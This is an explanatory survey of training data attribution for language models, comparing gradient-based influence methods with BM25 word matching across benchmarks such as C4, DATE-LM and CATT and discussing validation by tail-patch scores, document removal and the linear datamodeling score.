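On C4, TrackStar's top ten contained no supporting passage for 48.5% of queries. Some of the passages it returned were relevant in other ways. When the query asked for the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage mentioned his birth in Amsterdam and his family's Dutch ancestry. A reader would guess Dutch from this, but the passage doesn't state his language, so it counted as a miss. When the query asked who Disneyland is named after, the top passage began "Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw", which has the same form as the fact but is unrelated to Disney. Overall, 62% of the passages TrackStar retrieved contained at least part of the answer's name, and Chang and colleagues suggest that these may make the model more likely to produce that name in general.

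Others were simply wrong. For the city where Cadillac was formed, the first result was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics.

TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and as training went on. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that better models rely more on documents that state a fact outright. If so, some of BM25's lead comes from how their model learned, and the lead might shrink with a stronger model.

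### Swapping the answers to break word overlap

A query about Curie's birthplace and a page that states it will nearly always share the words "Curie" and "Warsaw", which gives BM25 an advantage because it scores pages by the words they share with the query. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that covers several uses of attribution, including choosing training data and filtering out toxic examples. For the factual part, they chose 20 answers, such as Italy, and collected questions with those answers. In half of the training examples for each answer, they replaced it with a fixed wrong one, such as Canada. They added 3,000 unrelated facts and fine-tuned three models on the resulting 5,473 examples.

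One altered example gave Canada as the country where caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, was created. After training, one of the models completed "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada", although he died in Italy. The queries were held-out prompts like this one, for which the model gave the swapped answer in all five attempts. The benchmark treats the altered examples with the same swap as the query's sources, so a query and its sources share an answer but are about different people or things.

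This changes what counts as a supporting document. The cheese example doesn't mention where Ferrero died, but it helped teach the model to write "Canada" where "Italy" would be correct, which is closer to a behaviour than to a fact.

Jiao and colleagues also ran the same methods on real facts from Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark. This test had 285 queries, each with ten supporting examples, and 6,708 training examples in all. The table gives the MRR in both tests. Grad-Sim compares gradients after scaling them to equal length, Grad-Dot compares them without scaling, and LESS is a gradient method designed to select training data.

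| Method | Real facts: Pythia 1B | Real facts: Llama 3.2 1B | Real facts: Llama 3.1 8B | Swapped answers: Pythia 1B | Swapped answers: Llama 3.2 1B | Swapped answers: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.680 | 0.797 | 0.850 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.111 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.465 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.273 | 0.317 | 0.010 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
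| EK-FAC | 0.197 | 0.083 | not run | 0.766 | 0.881 | not run |

On real facts, BM25 led by a wide margin. On swapped answers, the best gradient method beat BM25 for every model, but Grad-Dot's MRR on the largest model was 0.303, far below BM25's 0.826, and EK-FAC fell slightly short of BM25 on Pythia. These two results are exceptions to Jiao and colleagues' claim that attribution consistently outperforms the baselines on swapped answers.

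Jiao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the broken overlap, but this explains the numbers only in part. BM25's MRR was much the same in both tests, while the gradient methods improved greatly, which removing shared words doesn't explain by itself. Two other changes probably helped the gradient methods. By the published counts, each swapped answer had about 60 altered examples on average, against ten supporting examples per real fact, and a high MRR requires only one of them to rank high. The models may also have known many of the real facts from pretraining, in which case they learned little from the examples labelled as sources. The swapped answers were new, so their sources were certainly in the pool.

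### Varying one condition at a time

Benchmarks like these differ in their models, pools, queries and number of sources, so it's hard to tell why their results conflict. Yu and colleagues designed CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark), published in October 2026, to change one condition at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on two kinds of invented facts.

In the first task, each fact is a made-up function that always returns the same value. The function names and values are tokens the model had never trained on. Claude wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. A query has the form "The output of f7(67) is". The researchers banned the phrase "the output of" and the input numbers 1 to 100 from the documents, so the model has to apply the fact instead of completing a sentence it has seen.

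The other task uses sorting rules, such as one that sends suitcases with a red strap to the Birch queue and all others to the Cedar queue. The queries use different nouns, such as "valise", and combinations of properties that no document contains.

The researchers varied how many documents teach each fact, from 1 to 50, and how many facts there are. For the function task, they also made versions with distractors, which are single lines that copy the form of the query but are about another function, such as "The output of g7(31) is v7".

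#### Recall falls as a fact is repeated

The table gives Recall@N for the function task with 50 facts and no distractors. It also gives how many times the model trained on each document.

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
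| Passes over each document | 200 | 40 | 20 | 7 | 4 |

TRAK found almost every source when a fact had one document and almost none when it had 50. EK-FAC's recall also fell, though less steeply. Most of the other gradient methods had poor recall from the start, so it could not fall much. Neither how well the models learned the facts nor the size of the pool explains the drop, since the models answered the queries with 100% accuracy when each fact had at least five documents, and random ranking would score 0.02 in every column.

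Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the number of passes over each document also changed. A model with 50 documents per fact trained on each one only four times, compared with 200 times for a model with one document per fact. The drop could come from the additional documents, the fewer passes or both. Pretraining is closer to the right-hand column, because a common fact appears in many documents and the model usually trains on each of them only once or twice.

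With distractors, TRAK scored almost zero at every level of repetition, and EK-FAC averaged 0.06. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC was the best gradient method, averaging 0.19. BM25 averaged 0.96 with distractors and 1.00 on the rules.

#### Why the evidence gets lost

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to how gradient methods score documents. The usual score averages contributions from all of a document's tokens, but only a few of them state the fact. In a 240-token cheat sheet for a function, these are mainly the tokens that give the value. The rest add noise, which can outweigh the evidence from those few tokens.

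The loss makes this worse. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss described earlier, is −log p for a token to which the model gives probability p, and its slope with respect to p is −1/p. The log-odds loss, −log(p / (1 − p)), has the slope −1 / (p(1 − p)). Therefore

cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

If the model has learned the function and gives its value a probability of 0.999, the cross-entropy gradient for that token is a thousandth of the log-odds gradient. A word the model couldn't have predicted, such as the writer's choice of adjective, might have a probability of 0.2, which makes its cross-entropy gradient 80% of the log-odds gradient. Cross-entropy therefore gives the least weight to the tokens the model has learned best, which are often the ones that state the fact.

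This may also explain the effect of repetition. After 200 passes over one document, a model has probably memorised the whole text, filler included, so all its tokens have small gradients. After four passes over each of 50 documents, it has learned the value they share but not the surrounding filler, and the filler dominates the score.

#### The fix and its limits

Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss for computing the documents' gradients and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of the hardest cases, Grad-Dot with distractors and 50 documents per fact, Recall@N was 0.01 before these changes. The token change alone raised it to 0.30, the loss change alone to 0.35, and both together to 1.00. For the six methods to which both changes apply, recall averaged over all three settings rose by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 points (Grad-Dot).

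| Method | Functions, before → after | Functions with distractors, before → after | Sorting rules, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25, for comparison | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The large gains on the function task do not carry over fully to the rules, where EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.87 with five documents per rule to 0.41 with 50, even after the fix. The version of TrackStar in this table also lacks two of the corrections that Chang and colleagues used, including the one for templates that many queries share, so its scores may understate the full method's performance.

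Distractors lowered recall partly because each document's score was averaged over its tokens. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so averaging divides the real document's score by a number 20 times as large. When Yu and colleagues summed the token scores instead, with no other change, EK-FAC's recall with distractors rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

The distractors may also be more relevant than their labels indicate. The one paired with f7 has the same form as the query and ends in the same answer, v7. Training on it plausibly makes the model more likely to produce v7 after "The output of", whatever the function. A gradient method that ranks it high might be detecting a real influence, but the benchmark would count that ranking as an error.

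The log-odds loss removes the factor (1 − p), which is small for a well-learned token because another training step on it would barely change the model. Removing the factor helps to find the documents that state a fact, but the score then no longer estimates how giving a document a little more weight would change the finished model. It may be closer to what the model learned from the document earlier in training. The change also helped in a test on real facts, in which Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained, so its benefit is not limited to matching labels.

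### Why BM25 leads

The main evidence that gradient methods miss sources is how much their scores improve when only the formula changes. On C4, normalisation and a curvature correction raised the MRR from 0.003 to 0.338 with the same queries, labels and passages. In CATT, using the log-odds loss and the top ten tokens made some of the worst methods nearly perfect on the function task. The original formulas had therefore missed sources that a better formula could find. BM25 still leads on the sorting rules after the fix, and TrackStar still returns irrelevant results, such as the podcast advertisement for Cadillac.

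There is also good evidence that factual queries favour word matching. When Akyürek and colleagues varied the spelling of invented names, BM25's precision in the top ten was only about half that of TracIn. Their tests on real facts also support this, because both TracIn and comparing internal states worked best at the embedding layer, where the model first converts words into numbers. BM25 did so well on CATT because each function has a unique name that appears in both its documents and the query. Yu and colleagues call this a limitation and recommend tests where shared words are not a reliable shortcut.

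The way passages are labelled can add to BM25's advantage. Chang and colleagues labelled the Wikipedia sentences partly by matching names, and they acknowledge a slight bias towards shared words. But on C4 they used T5 to label passages by meaning, and BM25's lead over TrackStar was even wider, so labelling by name can't be the main reason for the lead.

Neither account covers the tail-patch results, which suggest that some passages counted as misses do affect the model. A gradient method could therefore work correctly and still score lower than BM25 on MRR, which gives no credit for such passages.

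On this evidence, BM25 is the better choice for anyone who only wants the page that states a fact, and it is by far the fastest. In CATT it ranked the documents in seconds on a CPU, while the group of methods that includes EK-FAC took up to 39 hours on a GPU. For checking an attribution method, BM25's score is most useful as a reference point. There is little reason to trust a method if its MRR is much lower than BM25's and its documents affect the model no more than BM25's do. On the Wikipedia sentences, TRAK failed both tests and TrackStar failed only the retrieval test.

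The gradient methods beat BM25 only when the candidate pool was small, with a few hundred examples in the invented-name test and 5,473 in the swapped-answer test. BM25 won easily on the two large sets, with 19.6 million and 365 million candidates, but nearly every query there shared names with its sources. None of the four studies tested queries that share few words with their sources against a whole pretraining corpus. TRAK's collapse suggests that the small-pool results might not hold in such a test.

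## Comparing influence rankings with text-similarity rankings

Measures such as MRR and Recall@k need a labelled source for every query, and many outputs have none. If a user types "A cat's favorite activity is usually" and the model continues with a paragraph about naps in the sun, thousands of pages about pets may have contributed, and no single one is the source. A researcher can still rank the same documents by estimated influence and by how many words they share with the query, then measure how much the two rankings overlap. This comparison doesn't require labelled sources, but the overlap is harder to interpret than a retrieval score because neither ranking is known to be correct.

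### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure is agreement at depth d:

agreement = (number of documents in the top d of both rankings) / d

If two top-100 lists share 11 documents, their agreement at depth 100 is 11%. Whether that is high depends on the size of the pool. If two rankings of N documents are unrelated, each document in one top-d list has a d/N chance of being in the other. For top-100 lists from a pool of 100,000 documents, the agreement expected by chance is 0.1%, or an average of a tenth of a document, and about nine in ten pairs of unrelated lists would share nothing. In a pool of 1,000 documents, the agreement expected by chance would be 10%, so 11% would be almost no evidence that the rankings are related.

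The comparison can also use a different depth for each ranking. For example, one can measure the share of BM25's top 100 that is in the top 1,000 by influence, for which the chance level is 1%. Swapping the two rankings can change the result.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, combined the agreement at every depth into one number, called rank-biased overlap. They imagine a reader who works down both lists and continues from each position to the next with probability p:

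rank-biased overlap = (1 − p) × sum over depths d of p^(d − 1) × (agreement at d)

With p = 0.99, the reader looks at 100 positions on average, and the first 100 depths carry 63% of the weight. Ordinary rank correlation weights all positions equally, so in a large pool it mostly measures how the two methods order documents unrelated to the query.

### Influence and BM25 on six small models

*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro et al., 2026) compares influence and text-similarity rankings for OLMo 2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and two sizes of GPT-2. The researchers used Google's Gemini to write 100 prompts, such as "The capital city of France is" and "If I had a superpower, it would be", and checked them by hand. Each model continued each prompt for up to 300 tokens, and the prompt and response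 together formed the query. For each query, the researchers ranked 100,000 random documents from the web corpus DCLM, cut to 300 tokens each, by influence using EK-FAC and by text similarity using BM25.

The table gives the results for OLMo 2 1B, averaged over the prompts, next to the levels expected by chance.

| Comparison | Measured | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Documents shared by the two top-100 lists | 11% | 0.1% |
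| The same, with curvature left out of the influence scores | 1% | 0.1% |
| BM25's top 100 found in the top 1,000 by influence | 34% | 1% |
| Influence's top 100 found in BM25's top 1,000 | 28% | 1% |
| BM25's top 100 found in the top 20,000 by influence | about 80% | 20% |
| Influence's top 100 found in BM25's top 20,000 | about 65% | 20% |

The two top-100 lists share 11 documents, about 110 times as many as unrelated lists would. BM25 doesn't use the model's parameters, so this overlap is good evidence that the influence scores respond to what the documents are about. But the other 89 documents on the influence list aren't on the BM25 list, and the overlap can't show whether they are real influences that BM25 missed or attribution errors.

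The average also hides large differences between prompts. For "Renewable energy sources include", the top three documents were nearly the same in both rankings. For "If you look closely, you will notice", the two sets had no documents in common, perhaps because the prompt contains no distinctive words to match. For a prompt about opening a locked door, BM25's third-ranked document was an irrelevant page about Scrum, a way of managing software projects. EK-FAC ranked that page 9,772nd, so the influence ranking was clearly better here.

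Leaving out the curvature reduced the overlap to about one document. Anders and colleagues conclude that better influence estimators agree more with BM25. This fits the earlier evidence that curvature corrections improve gradient methods. But an estimator could also agree more with BM25 by becoming more like a word search, so more agreement doesn't always mean a better estimator.

Several design choices make the 11% hard to generalize. Anders and colleagues ranked documents by the absolute size of their influence, so a page that made the response much less likely could rank first, and BM25 has no equivalent of such a page. They used the same DCLM sample for all six models, although the developers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen have not released their pretraining data, so those models may never have trained on some of the ranked documents. Even for OLMo 2, the sample holds at most 30 million tokens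 out of trillions. The pages that contributed most to a response were almost certainly not in it, so both methods were ranking whatever loosely related text the sample contained.

### Why the overlap is lopsided

At a depth of 1,000, the influence ranking included 34% of the top BM25 documents, while the BM25 ranking included 28% of the most influential documents. The gap had the same direction for all six models, but it closed for Gemma beyond rank 5,000. For OLMo 2, a statistical test over the 100 prompts found the gap far larger than chance would produce at almost every depth. Anders and colleagues describe the influence ranking as more informative because it predicts the top BM25 documents better than BM25 predicts the most influential ones.

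Errors in the influence scores could produce the same gap. Suppose an influence method ranked documents exactly as BM25 does, except that it wrongly put 50 irrelevant pages at the top for every query. All of BM25's top 100 would then be in the influence method's top 1,000, because none would rank lower than 150th. But only about half of the influence method's top 100 would be in BM25's top 1,000, because the other 50 would be the irrelevant pages. The influence method would look more informative in this comparison only because of those errors.

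Such errors are a realistic possibility here because Anders and colleagues' formula lacks unit normalisation, which keeps documents with large gradients from ranking high for many unrelated queries. But the gap would also appear if influence picked up both word overlap and subtler connections. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by checking how often the same documents came up for different prompts.

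### Retrieving by similarity and re-ranking by influence

Scoring the 100,000 documents for one prompt with OLMo 2 1B took about an hour on 16 V100 graphics processors, or 16 processor-hours. If processing time grows in proportion to the number of documents, scoring the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo 2 32B would take about 500,000 processor-hours per prompt, even with the 1-billion-parameter model. Scoring many prompts in one pass would reduce the time per prompt, but not enough for a tool meant to answer while the user waits.

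Anders and colleagues therefore propose retrieving candidates with BM25 and re-ranking only those by influence. They suggest adding this re-ranking to tools like OLMoTrace, which currently ranks its matches with BM25 alone. At the speed measured for a 1-billion-parameter model, one processor would take about ten minutes to re-rank 1,000 candidates and about two minutes to re-rank the roughly 230 snippets that OLMoTrace retrieves for an average answer.

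Anders and colleagues compared BM25 and influence rankings on OLMo 2 1B. For each query, they mixed one method's top 100 documents with 100 random documents and measured how well the other method's scores separated the two groups. Influence scores separated BM25's top documents from random ones with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, while BM25 scores separated influence's top documents from random ones with an AUC of only 0.63. They take the 0.83 as support for retrieving documents with BM25 and then refining the results with influence.

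The higher number supports using influence scores for the limited purpose of weeding out bad BM25 results, such as the Scrum page. The lower number matters more for finding the most influential documents in the corpus, because it measures how many of them BM25's candidates include. With 1,000 candidates out of 100,000, BM25 would discard 72% of the 100 documents with the highest influence scores. With 20,000 candidates, it would still discard about 35%. In a real corpus, 1,000 candidates would be a far smaller fraction of the documents, so the losses would probably be greater.

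*FastIF* (2020), an earlier paper on faster influence functions, found similar losses when it used a nearest-neighbour search to narrow down the roughly 390,000 training examples of a language-inference dataset. When the search kept 50,000 examples, it retained close to 60% of the most influential ones, and when it kept 5,000, it retained 20%. Both figures are well above chance, but the smaller search discarded most of the influential examples before their influence was computed.

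### Twelve methods compared in pairs

With only two rankings, it is hard to tell whether BM25 or EK-FAC is the outlier. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods in pairs. Four use gradients, including one with a curvature correction. Three use the model's internal states, two use text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) from separate models, and three use shared words, including BM25. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents.

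They measured alignment between methods in three ways:

- Representational alignment compares the lists of numbers that the methods use to represent documents. It is high if documents that are close together for one method are also close together for the other.
- Functional alignment is the correlation between the two rankings of the documents, calculated for each query and then averaged.
- Cross-method predictability uses random pairs of documents. For each query, a small classifier sees the difference between one method's scores for the two documents and guesses which of them the other method ranks higher. Guessing at random would be right half the time.

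Methods within a family generally had similar representations, but their rankings agreed only moderately. Agreement between families was low on all three measures, across models and tasks. Predictability was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for pairs of a word-matching method and an embedding method, so no gradient method exceeded 65% with BM25.

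Schoenegger and Roth also read the documents that each method ranked as most similar to a given example. Boilerplate, such as the instruction to adopt a persona in many training prompts, often distorted BM25's rankings. The gradient methods tended to group examples with the same structure or behaviour, sometimes across quite different topics. For instance, they grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date. A word search would have no basis for connecting these, but a model might well learn them as one behaviour.

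Gradient similarity and the curvature-corrected method had almost no rank correlation but high predictability. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more while disagreeing on the full ranking, but this seems doubtful because a full ranking is made up of such pairs. If two methods order 70% of pairs the same way for a query, Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the classifier can be right 70% of the time. If they order only 30% the same way for another query, tau is −0.4, but the classifier learns to reverse its guesses and is again right 70% of the time. Averaged over the two queries, the correlation is zero and the predictability is 70%. The two methods therefore most likely agree on some queries and nearly reverse each other on others, which would make them poor substitutes for each other.

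Schoenegger and Roth advise anyone who filters documents with a fast method before applying one that needs more compute to choose both from the same family. This advice conflicts with Anders and colleagues' proposal. Part of the difference comes from the set-ups. Almost any method can pick out the few documents on the right topic from a pool of random web pages, whereas 1,000 examples from one fine-tuning set look much alike. Schoenegger and Roth also used BM25 in an unusual way, treating two documents as similar if they share words with the same other documents, which may have weakened its agreement with the gradient methods. The two sets of results are still compatible, because two rankings can share 11 of their top 100 documents and have almost no correlation overall, and a filter that loses most of the influential documents is poor by either standard.

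Selecting candidates by embedding similarity instead of shared words doesn't solve the problem, because Schoenegger and Roth found negligible correlation between embedding and gradient rankings too. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* selects its candidates this way, on the reasoning that documents with a similar meaning are more relevant.

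### What agreement can validate

Agreement well above chance is a useful check that an influence method is not producing noise, especially when the query contains distinctive words. It is weak evidence that the scores are right, because two methods can make the same error or agree by construction. For example, a gradient method that looks only at the input embedding layer, which converts each token into numbers, gives a nonzero score only to documents that share at least one token with the query. It would agree with BM25 to some extent even if the model had learned nothing from those documents. If an influence method always matched BM25, there would be no reason to use it, since BM25 produces the same list in seconds.

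Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, show that neither ranking can serve as the standard for the other. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern, so they knew which sentences had taught it. They then ranked training sentences by how much more each one supported a correct test sentence than an incorrect variant. For pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", all of BM25's top ten sentences contained the pattern, compared with at most 30% for the influence methods. These pairs are easy for BM25 because the two sentences differ in a single word. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the influence methods' top ten contained the pattern, and BM25 did worse. A researcher without labels would have seen the rankings disagree in both cases and not known which to trust.

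Another check that needs no labels is to compare a method's rankings for the trained model and an untrained one. If they are much the same, the scores can't depend on what the model learned. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) ran this check on text classifiers in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. BM25 always fails because it doesn't use the model. For influence functions, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.02 on one dataset but −0.30 on another, so even they did not clearly pass.

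Disagreement with a word search can also be a sign that an influence method is working. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical rule without containing the construction itself. The 60,000 sentences they chose by influence scored about half as high on BM25 as the 60,000 that BM25 chose. When they retrained the model without each group in turn, removing the influence-selected group impaired its learning of the rule more.

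## Testing by retraining whether the retrieved documents matter

To find out whether a document changed the model, a researcher has to change the training and see what happens to the output. Retrieval scores and overlap with BM25 don't show this. The three main ways to change the training differ greatly in how much compute they need.

| Test | Extra training | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|
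| Tail-patch score | One step on each retrieved document, starting from the finished model | More training on the document would make the output more likely |
| Removing the top-ranked documents | One new run per query and method, plus control runs without random documents | The removed documents together helped to produce the output |
| Linear datamodeling score | Dozens to hundreds of runs on random subsets | The method's scores predict how the output changes with the data |

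### One extra training step

Chang and colleagues used the tail-patch score because they couldn't retrain an 8-billion-parameter model for every query. The score is measured directly, without approximating curvature, but it doesn't measure the document's effect during pretraining.

The tail-patch step trains on a single document, whereas each pretraining step of the C4 model covered about 3,900 passages (365 million passages read twice in 187,000 steps).

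Saturation lowers tail-patch scores as well as gradient scores for facts the model already knows well. If the finished model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 99%, one more training step on a page about Marie Curie from early in training can add at most one percentage point, even if that page did much to teach the model the fact. A page published after training could score well, although the model never trained on it.

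Later training can also erase part of what a document taught. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this by inserting thousands of documents at known points in the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B and checking every 1,000 steps how well the model predicted each one. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 steps at first raised the log-probability of their own text by 0.084 per token, but only 21% of that gain survived to the end. For documents inserted after step 20,000, when the learning rate was much lower, the initial gain was 0.022 and 82% of it survived. In both cases a gain of about 0.018 remained, so someone who looked only at the final checkpoint would conclude that early and late documents had taught the model the same amount.

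No training follows a tail-patch step, so the score measures a document's effect before the model forgets any of it. The score can therefore be higher or lower than the document's lasting effect in pretraining.

Researchers also calculate the tail-patch score in different ways. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a version that trains on all the top documents in one batch and records the change in log-probability. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on attribution from subsets of the training data, subtracts the change that random documents produce. If the probability of "Warsaw" rises by one percentage point, the log-probability rises by 0.69 when the starting probability is 1%, but by only 0.02 when it is 50%. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same definition.

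### Removing the top-ranked documents

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* proposes a method called DABGO and uses retraining to check the tail-patch score. Given a text that the model generated, DABGO trains one copy of the model on the text for ten steps and trains another for ten steps to make the text less likely. It then ranks training samples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. This relies on the hypothesis that influence is roughly symmetrical, so that if training on the generated text changes the model's predictions for a sample, training on the sample probably affected the generated text.

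The researchers trained one small GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and another on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. Their version of the tail-patch score is the absolute change in the text's probability, as a percentage of its original probability, so a document that makes the text less likely also counts as influential.

| Samples in the extra training step | Wikipedia model | Gutenberg model |
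|---|---|---|
| DABGO's top 20 | 77% | 471% |
| Gecko's top 20 | 15% | 259% |
| BM25's top 20 | 68% | 104% |
| TrackStar's top 20 | 10% | 61% |
| 20 random samples | 9% | 43% |

The paper's retraining check used four texts that the Gutenberg model had generated. It removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 samples, up to 0.6% of the training data, and trained a new model from scratch each time. The loss on the four texts was consistently highest after removing DABGO's samples. The paper concludes that the tail-patch score is a meaningful stand-in for retraining.

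This evidence is reassuring but weak because it rests on four texts and one tiny model. The paper also describes no control model retrained without random samples, so some of the differences could come from chance. The Gutenberg scores are noisy too, because even random samples changed the probability of the text by 43%.

The Wikipedia scores also conflict with those of Chang and colleagues, who found that TrackStar's documents affected the model about 2.5 times as much as BM25's. Here TrackStar barely beat random samples. The DABGO experiments used much smaller models and left out TrackStar's correction for features that queries share, which may explain the difference. A method that gets a good tail-patch score in one setting may not get one in another.

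Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, most of them related to hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10% as a control. The gap is strong evidence that the model learned what the test measures from the top-scoring tokens as a group.

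A removal test that finds no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the same fact from the remaining pages even if the attribution method was right about every page removed.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether a method's scores predict the results of many retrainings. A researcher draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each one and measures the output for a query. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the documents in it:

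predicted effect of subset S = sum of the scores of the documents in S

LDS = rank correlation between the predicted effects and the measured outputs, averaged over queries

A score of 1 means that the method ordered the subsets correctly for every query, and a score of 0 is what chance would produce. An invented example with four subsets shows the calculation for the query about Curie.

| Subset | Sum of the scores | Probability of "Warsaw" after training |
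|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 62% |
| B | 6 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 41% |
| D | 1 | 35% |

The method ranked C and D correctly but swapped A and B, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. Some researchers instead sum the scores of the removed documents and compare the total with the rise in loss.

Adding up scores assumes that each document's effect is independent of the others'. This fails for repeated facts, because removing one of two pages that state a fact may have no effect, while removing both may make the model lose it. Random subsets rarely reveal such cases. If ten pages state a fact and each subset leaves out half the data, only about one subset in 1,000 leaves out all ten, so 400 retrainings would most likely not produce a model trained without the fact. A high LDS therefore shows that a method predicts the modest changes random subsets cause, but it is much weaker evidence that the method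 finds every source of a fact.

Quirke and colleagues calculated the LDS of four methods on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text from the WikiText dataset. They used 50 queries and retrained the model 400 times.

| Method | What it uses from training | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final checkpoint, with full gradients | 0.26 |
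| TrackStar | The final checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

TrackStar scores lower partly because it compresses the gradients it stores. In *LoRIF*, TrackStar's LDS on GPT-2 small rose from 0.13 to 0.26 as the stored gradients grew from 36 to 575 gigabytes. EK-FAC scored 0.39 in *LoRIF* but 0.26 in the experiment by Quirke and colleagues, so the experimental set-up can matter as much as the choice of method.

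The *LoRIF* experiments provide a second check of the tail-patch score. Methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, and the relationship was nearly linear. The exception was RepSim, which compares the model's internal states. The tail-patch score is therefore a reasonable way to compare gradient methods when retraining is infeasible, but this correlation doesn't show that the score is accurate for any one document. The paper leaves validation at true pretraining scale to future work.

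*LoRIF*'s 2,550-run deletion experiment is the best available comparison for single documents. Predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.40 for LoRIF's own method and 0.36 for LoGra, so even with a tiny training set, these methods predicted the effect of one deletion only roughly.

### Why the fine-tuning results may not hold for pretraining

MAGIC's score of 0.98 comes from fine-tuning a small model, which takes far fewer steps than pretraining. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that learn a skill from scratch. They trained small GPT-2-style models on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic, then used MAGIC to estimate how each block of 512 tokens affected the model's performance on problems that require adding and then multiplying. The training data didn't include that combination.

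MAGIC failed on a full run of the 86-million-parameter model. The method works backwards through training, and its running gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵³, but a 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about 3 × 10³⁸. About 45% of the blocks had no finite score.

Capping the running gradient prevented the overflow but did not make the scores accurate. The LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, and either figure could easily be due to chance because each was based on only 12 subsets.

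MAGIC worked over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started the 152-million-parameter model from four saved checkpoints and scored only the next 100 steps. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99, while a plain comparison of gradients at one checkpoint scored close to zero. With the smaller model, a 400-step window gave an LDS of −0.08, although the batch size also changed. The 8-billion-parameter C4 model took 187,000 steps, so there is little reason to expect a score near 0.98 for its whole pretraining run.

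They also tested the assumption that a group's effect is the sum of its blocks' scores. Their arithmetic data came in four formats, including worked examples that write out each step. Worked examples were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the corpus, and just as over-represented among the most harmful 5%, so their average score was close to zero. When the researchers continued training without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed random blocks instead. Adding up the scores would have suggested that the worked examples hardly mattered as a group.

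The scores and the removal experiment aren't fully comparable, because the scores covered 100 steps and the experiment used eight passes through the data. The test problems also used the same format as the worked examples, so removing the examples may have reduced the model's familiarity with the format as well as its arithmetic skill. Still, judging the worked examples by their average score would have led to the wrong conclusion.

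### Removing a property and asking methods to find it

Sindlinger and colleagues avoided predicting the outcome of random removals. Their comparison of BM25 with influence methods on grammatical patterns was part of a larger experiment with three steps:

1. Search the corpus for every sentence with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern, and filter those sentences out.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. Keep only the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
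3. Run each attribution method on the full model and count how many of its top ten sentences for each item have the property.

The second step improves on labelling by search alone, because the model may not have learned a fact from a sentence that states it. If the filtered model still gives the right answer, it can learn the fact without the labelled sentences, and the item drops out of the test.

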